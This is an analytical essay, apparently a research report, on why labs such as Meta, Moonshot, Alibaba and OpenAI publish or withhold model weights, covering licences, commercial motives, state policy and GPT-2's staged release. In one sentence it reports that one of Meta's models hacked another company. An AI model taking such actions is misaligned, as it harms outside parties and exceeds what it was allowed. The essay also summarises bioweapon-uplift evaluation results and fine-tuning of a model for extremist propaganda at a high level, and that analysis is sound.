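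Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, supports the claim that the model was risky. Under Meta's rules, a deployment is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to any of several scenarios leading to a catastrophe, such as people with little training making a biological weapon. Meta tested the model's scientific knowledge, its ability to correct laboratory procedures, and its help with obtaining, producing and releasing dangerous agents. The model scored well above human experts on some tests. Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution, so it rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied.

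Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after adding safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. Much of this protection works only when Meta hosts the model, so the high rating was a good reason to keep the weights private, at least until Meta had safeguards that worked without its servers.

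But the assessment did not compare an open release with a closed one. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons, since it was offering Muse Spark only in its own products. The published evidence therefore shows why hosted access needed safeguards, but not how much more dangerous an open release would have been.

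Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tasks that typically hold back someone trying to make a weapon, and the results suggest that the added danger might have been modest.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Strongest of the three open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

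Muse Spark did better on the chemical tasks, somewhat worse on the biological ones and equally well on the rest. If these tests measure the relevant abilities, people who wanted help with such tasks could already get much of it from a downloadable model. The results weaken the case that biological risk alone obliged Meta to withhold Muse Spark, though another release could still do harm and three scores cannot establish how dangerous a model is.

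The order of events also makes it unlikely that safety was the original reason. The lab's leaders had discussed a closed model in July 2025, when the division was weeks old. By December, before anyone had published an assessment of the new model, reporters were linking the plan to sales. The test results may have confirmed a decision that Meta was already close to making. Wang's explanation was not necessarily a pretext, because a company can have two reasons for a decision, each sufficient on its own.

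The way Meta made the risk decision adds to the uncertainty. Its report lists the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as the key decision-makers, with legal, policy, risk and compliance teams reviewing their work. Wang, the chief AI officer, also led the lab that built the model, and Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* had described him as apparently favouring closed models. Both his apparent preference and the safety finding supported keeping the model closed, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more to him.

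### Meta's return to open weights

On 5 August 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, again without publishing the weights. Five days later it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good personal computer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

Meta reversed its closed launch within one working week, and it probably staged the two announcements for effect, though the plan may have become more ambitious over the summer. Meta had been planning open versions since at least April. On 28 July, a week before the closed launch, the Wall Street Journal published an essay by Zuckerberg (2026), *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, it made the same arguments as the much longer essay that accompanied Glimmer.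 Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, thought instead that such a quick reversal looked more like a response to something than a strategic decision.

Meta kept its promise on 15 October, when it published the weights as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's announcement, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), confirms that this was the promised model. The release came 71 days after the closed launch and more than nine weeks after the promise. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters and seven outside services that offered the model from the first day. The licence is tighter than Glimmer's. Its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some others must pay or ask permission.

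AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta considered Muse Spark Open less capable than Muse Wonder, which had come out that Monday. It also counts Spark Open as only the second open-weight Muse model, after Glimmer, so Wonder had launched closed. OpenAI had done something similar with gpt-oss and GPT-5. Each company released an open-weight model in the same week that it launched a stronger closed one, when the open model was worth less to it.

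#### What Zuckerberg said and what Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg gave his reasons for returning to open models in Meta's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies or governments will control superintelligence. He writes that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win unfairly in court, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where he expects widely available models to help defenders more than attackers. He also wants American open models to be the best in the world.

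His conviction may be sincere, but it does not determine what Meta should do with its weights, because a free hosted assistant also puts AI in many people's hands. He promises such an assistant for billions of users in the essay, but on open models he promises only to resume releasing "some". Something else must explain why Meta published the weights of Glimmer and Spark 1.2 and withheld Wonder's.

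Commercial reasons fill much of this gap. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to reassure investors, and to have a political argument for government support. Patience, whose firm advises many technology companies, adds that openness costs Meta less than it costs its rivals because Meta earns its money from advertising. Meta was never likely to sell much access to a 30-billion-parameter model, given the free alternatives. When people run Glimmer on their own computers, Meta doesn't pay for the computing. Patience also thinks open models could help Meta reach laptops and desktops, where an assistant can work with a person's files and calendar. On phones, Apple and Google reserve much of that access for themselves.

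Releasing weights also has drawbacks for Meta. It offers a discount to API customers who let it train on their requests, but it gets no such data from people who run a downloaded copy. Its free cash flow had fallen 91% in a year and it planned to invest at least $130 billion in 2026, so revenue from its models would help. Patience's argument that openness costs little is convincing for Glimmer but less so for Spark 1.2, which Meta was already selling. The restrictive licence and the launch of Wonder would have limited the loss.

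#### Why the danger became acceptable

Safety does not readily explain why Meta returned to open weights. Spark 1.2 was newer and more advanced than the model Wang had considered too risky. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the August announcement also came only days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

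Meta says it gave Spark Open additional safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. If this training can survive an attempt to remove it, Meta has solved a problem it had in April. In its announcement, Meta mentions strong safeguards but doesn't say whether testers tried to train them away. It published detailed results with the weights and said a full evaluation report would follow soon. Because the release was irreversible, Meta should have published the full report first, while outsiders could still affect the decision.

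Meta's tolerance for risk may also have changed. In April it treated its inability to rule out a serious contribution to biological weapons as enough for a high rating. Zuckerberg sounds less worried in his August essay. He argues that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, that governments should concentrate on controlling physical materials, and that Meta should adjust its approach if harmful examples begin to appear. He still wants labs to reduce biological risks, but waiting for harmful examples is a poor plan because Meta cannot undo a release.

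The essay also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. The new arrangement provides more oversight than Meta had in April, when two executives led the risk decision. But Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors. The essay also leaves unclear whether the board could stop a release it found unsafe. Spark Open was an early chance to see the arrangement at work, but Meta's announcement of the model does not mention the board.

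Even a strong board would decide only whether a model was safe enough to publish, and management would still choose whether to publish a safe one. If the arrangement works, it could prevent some commercially attractive releases, but it would not make Meta more open.

### Did the people change before the policy?

A defender of the norms explanation can reply that Meta's culture changed along with its strategy. The researchers most attached to openness lost influence in 2025. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some in FAIR, the research laboratory that LeCun had founded. LeCun's plan to leave became public the next month. According to CNBC's sources, several of the expensive new recruits questioned open source and preferred a more powerful proprietary model. On this view, Meta closed its models because supporters of openness had given way to skeptics.

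This is a serious objection, because the policy did follow the new recruits' views. But Zuckerberg brought them in after Llama 4 had failed, and largely because of that commercial setback. The setback may have led to a closed model through them. We can't know whether the old team would have persuaded Zuckerberg to keep publishing weights, since he never had to choose between their wishes and a model he wanted to sell.

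The return to open weights is more informative because no comparable change of leadership preceded it. Wang still led the lab, and he confirmed that Meta would release Spark 1.2. LeCun had not come back. Some of Wang's researchers may have pressed for openness in private, but none of the reports about the reopening mentions such pressure. They mention Chinese competition, lost momentum and policy in Washington.

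| Change of policy | Staff | Commercial position | Assessed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-3, 2020 | Mostly the same; the best-known departures came later | Microsoft's investment and a first product to sell | More concern about misuse since GPT-2 |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, 2025 | Sutskever and several safety leaders had left | DeepSeek offered a strong model free | A stronger model, but similar ones already public |
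| Meta withholds Muse Spark, 2026 | New leaders and many departures | Llama 4 had failed; Meta wanted to sell access | High biological risk, found after talk of closing had begun |
| Meta publishes Spark 1.2, 2026 | Same leaders | Chinese labs led in open models; Meta had a stronger model to sell | A stronger model with more safety training |

The commercial position changed before all four decisions, which is not true of either of the other columns. Two companies are too few to prove that these changes drove the decisions, and someone looking for a commercial change in a fast-moving industry will usually find one. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter partly eases that second concern, because he linked Meta's openness to its not selling access before the company tried to sell it.

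Hiring seems to have become a weaker reason for openness as the two companies grew richer. Openness helped attract recruits to OpenAI in 2016 and, according to GZERO Media, to Meta in 2023. By 2025 Meta was offering recruits very large pay packages, and some of the people it attracted preferred closed models. Neither company is known to have changed its policy because researchers threatened to leave.

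OpenAI last published its strongest language model in 2019, before it had an API, and Meta published its strongest models while it was not trying to sell access to Llama. Since they began selling access, both companies have kept their best models closed and published weaker ones. Safety concerns could also explain this, because the models that earn the most are also the most capable. We could separate the two explanations if a company published a dangerous model that it could not sell, or withheld a harmless model that it could sell.

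## Why Chinese labs release their weights

OpenAI and Meta stopped publishing their best models once they began selling access to them. Chinese labs sell access too, yet several published their strongest models in 2026, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Competition explains more of this than state policy or researcher culture. Chinese labs wanted foreign customers who had barely heard of them and had reasons not to trust them, and the labs often lacked the chips to serve those customers themselves. The Chinese government has encouraged openness, but its clearest endorsement came after the labs had chosen it. Many of their researchers believe in openness, but openness has also been good for business so far.

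### The position Chinese labs share

In February 2024 Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, told Tencent News that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would most likely be unreasonable". He said laggards were usually the ones who did that, in remarks quoted in ChinaTalk's *Kimi*. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and according to the blog Interconnected, it attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later generations. In July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot published the weights of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

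Other companies changed course at about the same time. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Moonshot, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax as adjusting within months of R1. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had spoken against open source, published its Ernie 4.5 models. These companies probably copied a tactic that had worked for DeepSeek, since it is less likely that they all came to believe in open source within a year. Nathan Lambert gives a similar explanation in *Kimi K3*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thinks most Chinese labs share OpenAI's and Anthropic's core aim of building the best model they can, and first published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area.

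American start-ups need attention too, but Chinese labs had further reasons to publish their weights. One was a price war at home. *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free"), an article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, reports that the price of using the same model in China fell from a few yuan per million tokens (pieces of text) to a few tenths of a yuan, while foreign customers would pay several times as much. Chinese labs therefore had to sell abroad to grow.

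Foreign customers may not want to send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers, and they don't have to if they can download the weights. Zhipu also gets around distrust by launching models anonymously. In August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared without a maker's name on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. It became the most used model there on its first day, and six days later Zhipu said it was GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights. TMTPost notes that anonymity keeps testers from marking a model down for being Chinese.

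Another reason is the shortage of chips, which US export controls have made worse. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it did not have enough computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A lab that has to turn customers away loses little when other companies use its weights to serve them.

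Yang's remark about laggards no longer describes Moonshot very well. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis when it became available through Moonshot's API in October 2026. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Moonshot still published the weights on 4 November. A lab evidently does not have to be far behind to publish its best model, but Moonshot was not in first place, so it has yet to face the choice Yang described.

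### What Moonshot's researchers have said

After K2 came out, Moonshot engineer Justin Wong gave three reasons for releasing the weights in a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, which ChinaTalk translated. Wong wrote that the company "obviously wanted to gain some recognition", and that a closed K2 would have received much less attention. Outside developers could also do work that Moonshot didn't have the staff for. Within a day they had adapted K2 to run on Apple computers and made a compressed version. Wong's most important reason was that openness holds a lab to a higher technical standard. Anyone with the weights should be able to reproduce the model's performance, so the lab can't impress people with tricks in the product around it.

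The last reason resembles a scientific norm, since it treats a result as valid only if others can reproduce it. But Wong valued the discipline because it would lead to better models, which the company also wanted. The recognition also had fairly clear commercial value. Moonshot spent more on advertising than any other Chinese AI firm in 2024, then cancelled most of its advertisements on other companies' platforms in February 2025. Wong said DeepSeek had proved that "capability was the best form of advertisement". If so, publishing K2 partly replaced the advertising Moonshot had cancelled.

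The engineers also seem to have felt that they belonged to a community. Su Jianlin, another member of the team, wrote that they had kept part of DeepSeek's design in K2 as a tribute, because K2 was Moonshot's first large open model. A colleague, Liu Shaowei, was more practical, saying they reused DeepSeek's architecture because nothing else they tested had clearly beaten it.

In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes meeting three of Moonshot's senior research staff in Beijing in April 2026. They professed a deep faith in open source and acknowledged that the company's marketing team was more interested in closed models, which could bring in revenue. This is rare evidence of researchers and commercial staff at one company wanting different things, and Moonshot continued to publish its weights. But one of the researchers also said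 that without free releases "no-one knows who we are", so they had a business reason as well. Colville warns that the company was trying to charm a group of Western writers.

The researchers said they earned less than people at other labs. That fits the idea that scientists accept lower pay for openness, but the benefit these researchers said they relished was the lack of bureaucracy and office politics.

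### Charging the companies that host a model

Three months after that meeting, Moonshot published K3 with a stricter licence than K2's. Willison (2026) compares the two in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. K2's licence required only that very large products display the model's name. Under K3's, a company that sells hosted access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its whole corporate group earns more than $20 million in any twelve months. Everyone else can still download, study and alter the model, and large companies can use it internally without paying.

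The licence gave the researchers their open weights and the marketing team a possible source of revenue. We don't know whether the two groups bargained over it, but a compromise might have looked like this. TMTPost reports that Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from hosting K3. That figure comes from three anonymous sources, who said the talks were at an early stage.

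When K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The licence may explain why most did not undercut Moonshot, but they could also have matched its price because customers were willing to pay it.

MiniMax has also restricted commercial use. Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial-Ready Chinese Open-Source LLMs Ending?*, reports that MiniMax's licence for M2.7 prohibited all commercial use. After an argument about what counted as commercial, the company revised the text to say that personal, academic and non-profit uses were allowed. The licence for M3, released in June 2026, is more generous. Its threshold is $20 million in annual revenue from the product that uses the model, and commercial users below that must display "Built with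 MiniMax M3" and notify the company once.

Alibaba's terms differ from model to model. The company used the standard Apache licence for Qwen3.8-27B but wrote its own for the much larger Qwen3.8-Max. Under the Max licence, companies earning over $50 million a year need a separate agreement to sell hosted models or certain AI assistants for work, eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports. eWeek interprets the small model as a way to attract developers who will later pay for the large one. Alibaba also withheld part of the large model. The published weights work only with text, while the hosted version accepts images and handles up to a million tokens by default, according to Qwen's model card and DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

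Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is far smaller than Max, yet its licence requires every company that sells hosted models or AI work assistants to get permission, with no revenue threshold. Alibaba therefore doesn't simply restrict its larger models more. One possible reason is that only big companies can afford to host Max, while many small ones could host Flash-Next and compete with Alibaba's cloud. The licence lists Alibaba's own QwenWork as an example of the work assistants it restricts.

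These terms are good evidence of firm strategy, because they restrict companies that might take a lab's customers but barely affect researchers. Concern about misuse would not explain them, since someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need a hosting agreement. They also break with programmers' open-source tradition, which does not allow a licence to exclude commercial uses. The terms conflict less with the scientific norm, because anyone can still examine the model and build on it.

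### Do the companies that need money behave differently?

| Company | Main income from AI | Foreign customers | Stock-market listing | Recent licence terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cloud computing, including hosted models | Developers abroad build on Qwen | New York and Hong Kong, long before Qwen | Apache for Qwen3.8-27B; limits on hosting Max and Flash-Next |
| Moonshot | API, over 70% of revenue | Relies on foreign hosts to meet demand | Has reportedly filed confidentially in Hong Kong | Large hosts of K3 need an agreement |
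| Zhipu | API and developer platform, 86.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026 | Launches models anonymously on foreign platforms | Hong Kong | MIT for GLM-5.3-Flash |
| MiniMax | Sales abroad, about 60% of revenue | Built an Arabic model for a Saudi state-backed company | Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 | Conditions on all commercial use of M3 |

TMTPost, the source of most of these figures, argues that each company's income determines its licence, but Zhipu and Moonshot have similar sources of income and chose nearly opposite terms. In TMTPost's view, Zhipu can use the permissive MIT licence because it earns its money from its own API, and wide use of its models will lead customers back to that API, while Moonshot depends on other companies to host its models and so has to charge them. However, Moonshot also gets more than 70% of its revenue from its API.

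Computing capacity may explain the difference better. Zhipu apparently had capacity to spare, since it served Ox Alpha free to more than 500,000 users on Chinese-made chips, while Moonshot had to turn subscribers away. The models also differ in value. K3 was Moonshot's flagship, while Flash costs a tenth as much to use as the full GLM-5.3, which leaves other hosts little room to undercut Zhipu.

A stock-market listing seems to put companies under competing pressures to attract public attention and to earn revenue. Zhipu's share price rose by more than 38% on the day it revealed that an earlier anonymous model was its GLM-5, so attention is valuable to a listed company. But investors also want revenue, and TMTPost thinks a deal with the big American cloud companies would help Moonshot show that it has a lasting source of income before it goes public. Zhipu and MiniMax are both listed in Hong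 Kong but publish weights on quite different terms, so a listing alone does not predict which terms a company will choose.

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax needed money when they released their model weights, and they expected openness to help them get it. Moonshot had ordinary venture investors to satisfy when it released K2, and Zhipu and MiniMax were preparing to sell shares to the public when they released their best open models at the end of 2025. The Chinese technology entrepreneur Zhang Peng has suggested that Liang Wenfeng could choose openness for DeepSeek because Liang did not need money. This is plausible, since a hedge fund supported DeepSeek for years.

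Zhang's point explains licences better. DeepSeek mostly lets anyone host its models without paying, while Moonshot and MiniMax have begun to ask large commercial users for a share of what they earn. A founder with plenty of money can act on a belief in openness even at a financial cost, while founders with less can still publish but have to find a way to make money from the release. Zhipu's use of the MIT licence is an exception, and it will be a stronger counterexample if Zhipu keeps those terms for a flagship model that other companies can host cheaply.

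### Departures from the Qwen team

If researcher culture drives release, a company should become less open when the people who believe in openness leave. Junyang Lin, the technical leader of Qwen and its best-known public advocate, left Alibaba in March 2026. Alibaba offered the next generation, Qwen 3.7, only through its API while its Chinese rivals were publishing weights. The Italian site AI-Radar connected this with Lin's departure, but the full order of events makes the connection much less convincing.

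| Date | What Alibaba did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Started its Max line of flagship models, without publishing weights |
| March 2026 | Lost Junyang Lin |
| By April 2026 | Kept its newest image, video and multimodal models closed |
| By June 2026 | Offered Qwen 3.7 only through its API |
| July 2026 | Promised open weights for Qwen3.8-Max, days after Moonshot announced K3 |
| 12–14 August 2026 | Published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and then Qwen3.8-27B |
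| 16 November 2026 | Launched Qwen4-Max without weights |
| Early December 2026 | Published the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B |

Alibaba kept its flagships closed for more than a year while Lin was there. It had also begun to close its video models before he left. AI Central reports that versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Alibaba's WAN video generator had open weights and over 30 million combined downloads, but that the company offered version 2.5 only as a hosted service. More than a hundred developers supported a request for the 2.5 weights, without success.

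Alibaba published its first open flagship five months after Lin left. The researchers who remained may have wanted this as much as he would have, but a competitor's success is a simpler explanation. Alibaba announced the model within days of K3 taking the lead among open models. Lin's departure could have contributed to the decision about Qwen 3.7, but it can't explain why Alibaba released the weights of its best model in August and withheld those of the next one in November.

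### Encouragement from Beijing

The Chinese state could influence releases by ordering them, rewarding them, or not forbidding them. There is good evidence that it permits and encourages open models, but hardly any that it orders companies to publish weights.

The Chinese government supported open source before today's language models existed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the government's 2017 AI development plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general. In August 2025 the government issued its "AI+" plan, which Hugging Face describes as a turn towards using AI throughout the economy. Cheap models that any factory can adapt help with that, so the plan gives companies a reason to release useful models, but not necessarily their best ones.

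According to RedMonk, China also subsidises companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu through its national AI investment fund and similar vehicles. RedMonk mentions no condition that they publish weights. Subsidies could still matter by making a lab less dependent on revenue, and *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* warns that outsiders probably cannot establish how financially independent the Chinese labs are. This uncertainty is the largest gap in the case against a state explanation.

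The strongest endorsement came on 17 July 2026, when President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Lambert knew of no senior Chinese leader who had publicly discussed open-source AI before. The next day, the Beijing government promoted K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). In November, People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, praised K3.1 Pro in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) and cited a ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. It also assured readers that openness does not mean giving up commercial returns.

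The labs had changed course a year or more before Xi's speech, and Moonshot announced K3 the day before it. Alibaba's promise to open Qwen3.8-Max came within days of both the speech and K3's announcement, so either could have prompted it. But four months later, with Xi's endorsement still in place, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model. A company so exposed to Chinese regulators would hardly have done that if it had been ordered to publish its flagship models. ByteDance, whose Doubao app had more than 100 million daily users by December 2025, has published only selected models and tools. Officials may have made private requests to particular companies, but they have clearly not imposed a general rule.

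The government could also stop releases, and Webster concludes that it did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported analysts' warnings that Beijing might soon tighten its rules. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt tighter rules, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

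Chinese labs can release their weights only as long as Beijing permits it, whatever their researchers or managers want. But permission alone cannot explain why so many of the strongest open models are Chinese, because American labs were also free to publish their weights and the leading ones mostly chose not to.

### Washington's threat to ban Chinese models

The White House floated its ban on American companies' use of Chinese models within a week of K3's announcement. On 22 July three senior officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a practice called distillation. One called it a "heist". Colville cites a test by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found signs of training on an older Claude model but not on Fable 5.

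Two days later, a group led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter against restrictions that Jensen Huang promoted. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* reports that Anthropic declined to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never sought to ban open weights, but that the United States should keep restricting China's access to powerful chips and punish foreign companies that train on Western models' outputs.

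The government dropped the idea, so we can't see how Chinese labs would have responded to a ban, but they kept publishing under the threat of one. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, the date it had promised, and Alibaba followed in August. That could mean they would publish even without American customers, but they may just have expected the threat to pass. Axios, quoted by Lambert, reported that American officials had considered several other restrictions on Chinese labs in 2025 without adopting them.

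A ban would have affected the labs differently depending on their licences. An American company can download a model under the MIT licence without dealing with the Chinese developer. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would clearly allow the government to forbid this, because the download might count as an exempt transfer of information. K3's licence, however, requires large hosts to sign a contract with Moonshot, which sanctions can easily prohibit. By charging American hosts, Moonshot gave Washington a simpler way to cut off its income. If the threat of a ban returns, strategy would lead Moonshot to loosen the licence or look for hosts outside the United States.

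Restrictions on chips, which Amodei prefers, make it harder for Chinese labs to train strong models and to serve the models they have already trained. A lab that cannot serve its own customers gives up less revenue by publishing its weights. Tighter chip controls could therefore leave China with weaker models and give its labs more reason to release their weights.

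## Whether staged release became a norm among researchers

Researchers who believe in openness have mostly worked for labs that expected to gain from it, so it is hard to tell what their norms achieve on their own. Caution can also be a norm, and one attempt to spread it involved people who had no model to sell. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and hoped that the rest of the field would hold back in similar cases. Several groups did, but two master's students published a full-sized copy before OpenAI had finished its staged release. Later efforts to write a shared rule produced advice and paperwork, which labs could ignore. Many researchers still favour caution, and by 2026 some of the most serious doubts about releasing powerful models came from employees of the companies that build them.

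### How OpenAI released GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but even on familiar subjects it produced reasonable text only about half the time. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam.

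OpenAI knew that other groups could build a copy, but expected the delay to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what such models would mean. It also wanted to start a debate about publication norms, as biotechnology and cybersecurity researchers had done long before. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

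In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it published a medium-sized version and adopted staged release for the rest of the family. It gave partners in AI and security research early access to the two largest versions. Before each step, OpenAI considered, among other things, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, so outsiders could affect the schedule.

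| Date of release in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the last step of GPT-2's staged release, nearly nine months after the first. OpenAI initially gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models than it did later.

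### What OpenAI's partners found

Four research organisations studied the GPT-2 models while OpenAI held back the largest one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Cornell University studied whether people believed the models' text, and the University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the text after someone had retrained the model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined what extremists could do with the models.

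In Cornell's research, which also produced the credibility scores in the table, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles from the model's better attempts, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on the writings of four ideological movements, from white supremacy to anarchism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. Their experiment resembled today's worst-case fine-tuning tests.

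Detection proved difficult. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written. A detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

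In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to publish the largest one. By November it knew that extremists could adapt the model and that nobody could reliably detect the results, but it published the largest version anyway. OpenAI reasoned in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the largest model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, and that the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Both points are fair, but comparing each model only with the one before it is a weak safeguard, because a lab could reach any level of danger through enough small steps.

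Other groups had published larger language models since August, so holding GPT-2 back any longer did little to protect people. OpenAI kept to its schedule for the last stage partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The example is incomplete because no test result ever stopped a stage, and we can't tell whether a bad result would have stopped one.

### What other researchers objected to

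Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, described the reaction among academics as largely negative. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written the day after the announcement, he estimated that anyone could train such a model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* listed François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, as a critic and noted that outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results.

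Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, made a more general argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the lab to publish. He distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, but that deception loses much of its power once everyone knows it is possible. He thought Photoshop did little harm because people learned to distrust photographs. Zhang accepted that a short delay might make sense for an especially dangerous deceptive technology if the lab committed to a release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the common assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

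The digital-rights group EFF focused on how OpenAI made its decision. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists, who then wrote alarming headlines, but had given academics no access. It had also compared its decision to "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF replied that no manufacturer could fix society's vulnerability to believable fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. It also warned that if one respected lab withheld its work, secrecy could become acceptable at others, and called for independent researchers to agree on a process first.

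EFF was largely right about the analogy, because nine months of preparation did not produce a reliable detector. Its warning about secrecy is harder to judge, because the leading labs did become more closed, but they also began selling access to their models, which would have been reason enough to do so. Some people commenting on the release wanted a shared standard. Ryan Lowe of McGill University, quoted in Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, said that machine-learning researchers "really, really" needed to start talking openly about ethical release.

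### The copy that stayed private

Connor Leahy, then a student and later a founder of EleutherAI, tried to rebuild the full GPT-2 by himself, using chips that Google lent him. He spent about 200 hours and between €600 and €800, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that quotes his explanation of the same title. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to, and gave his reasons in an essay of about 11,000 words.

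OpenAI contacted Leahy almost at once. He talked for an hour with three of its staff, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, which improved his opinion of them, but he still planned to publish. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, then changed his mind. On 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private.

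He still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2, but he now argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He wrote that "postponing a release because of added evaluation should be the norm". The norm clearly changed his decision without much changing his view of the immediate danger, and he had no customers or investors to consider.

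But Leahy gave up little by withholding this model. In *Addendum*, he wrote that OpenAI had helped him discover how poor his copy was. On one test of predicting words, where lower scores are better, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as the smallest version of OpenAI's model, which OpenAI had published in February. He thought his copy might still save someone time in building a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

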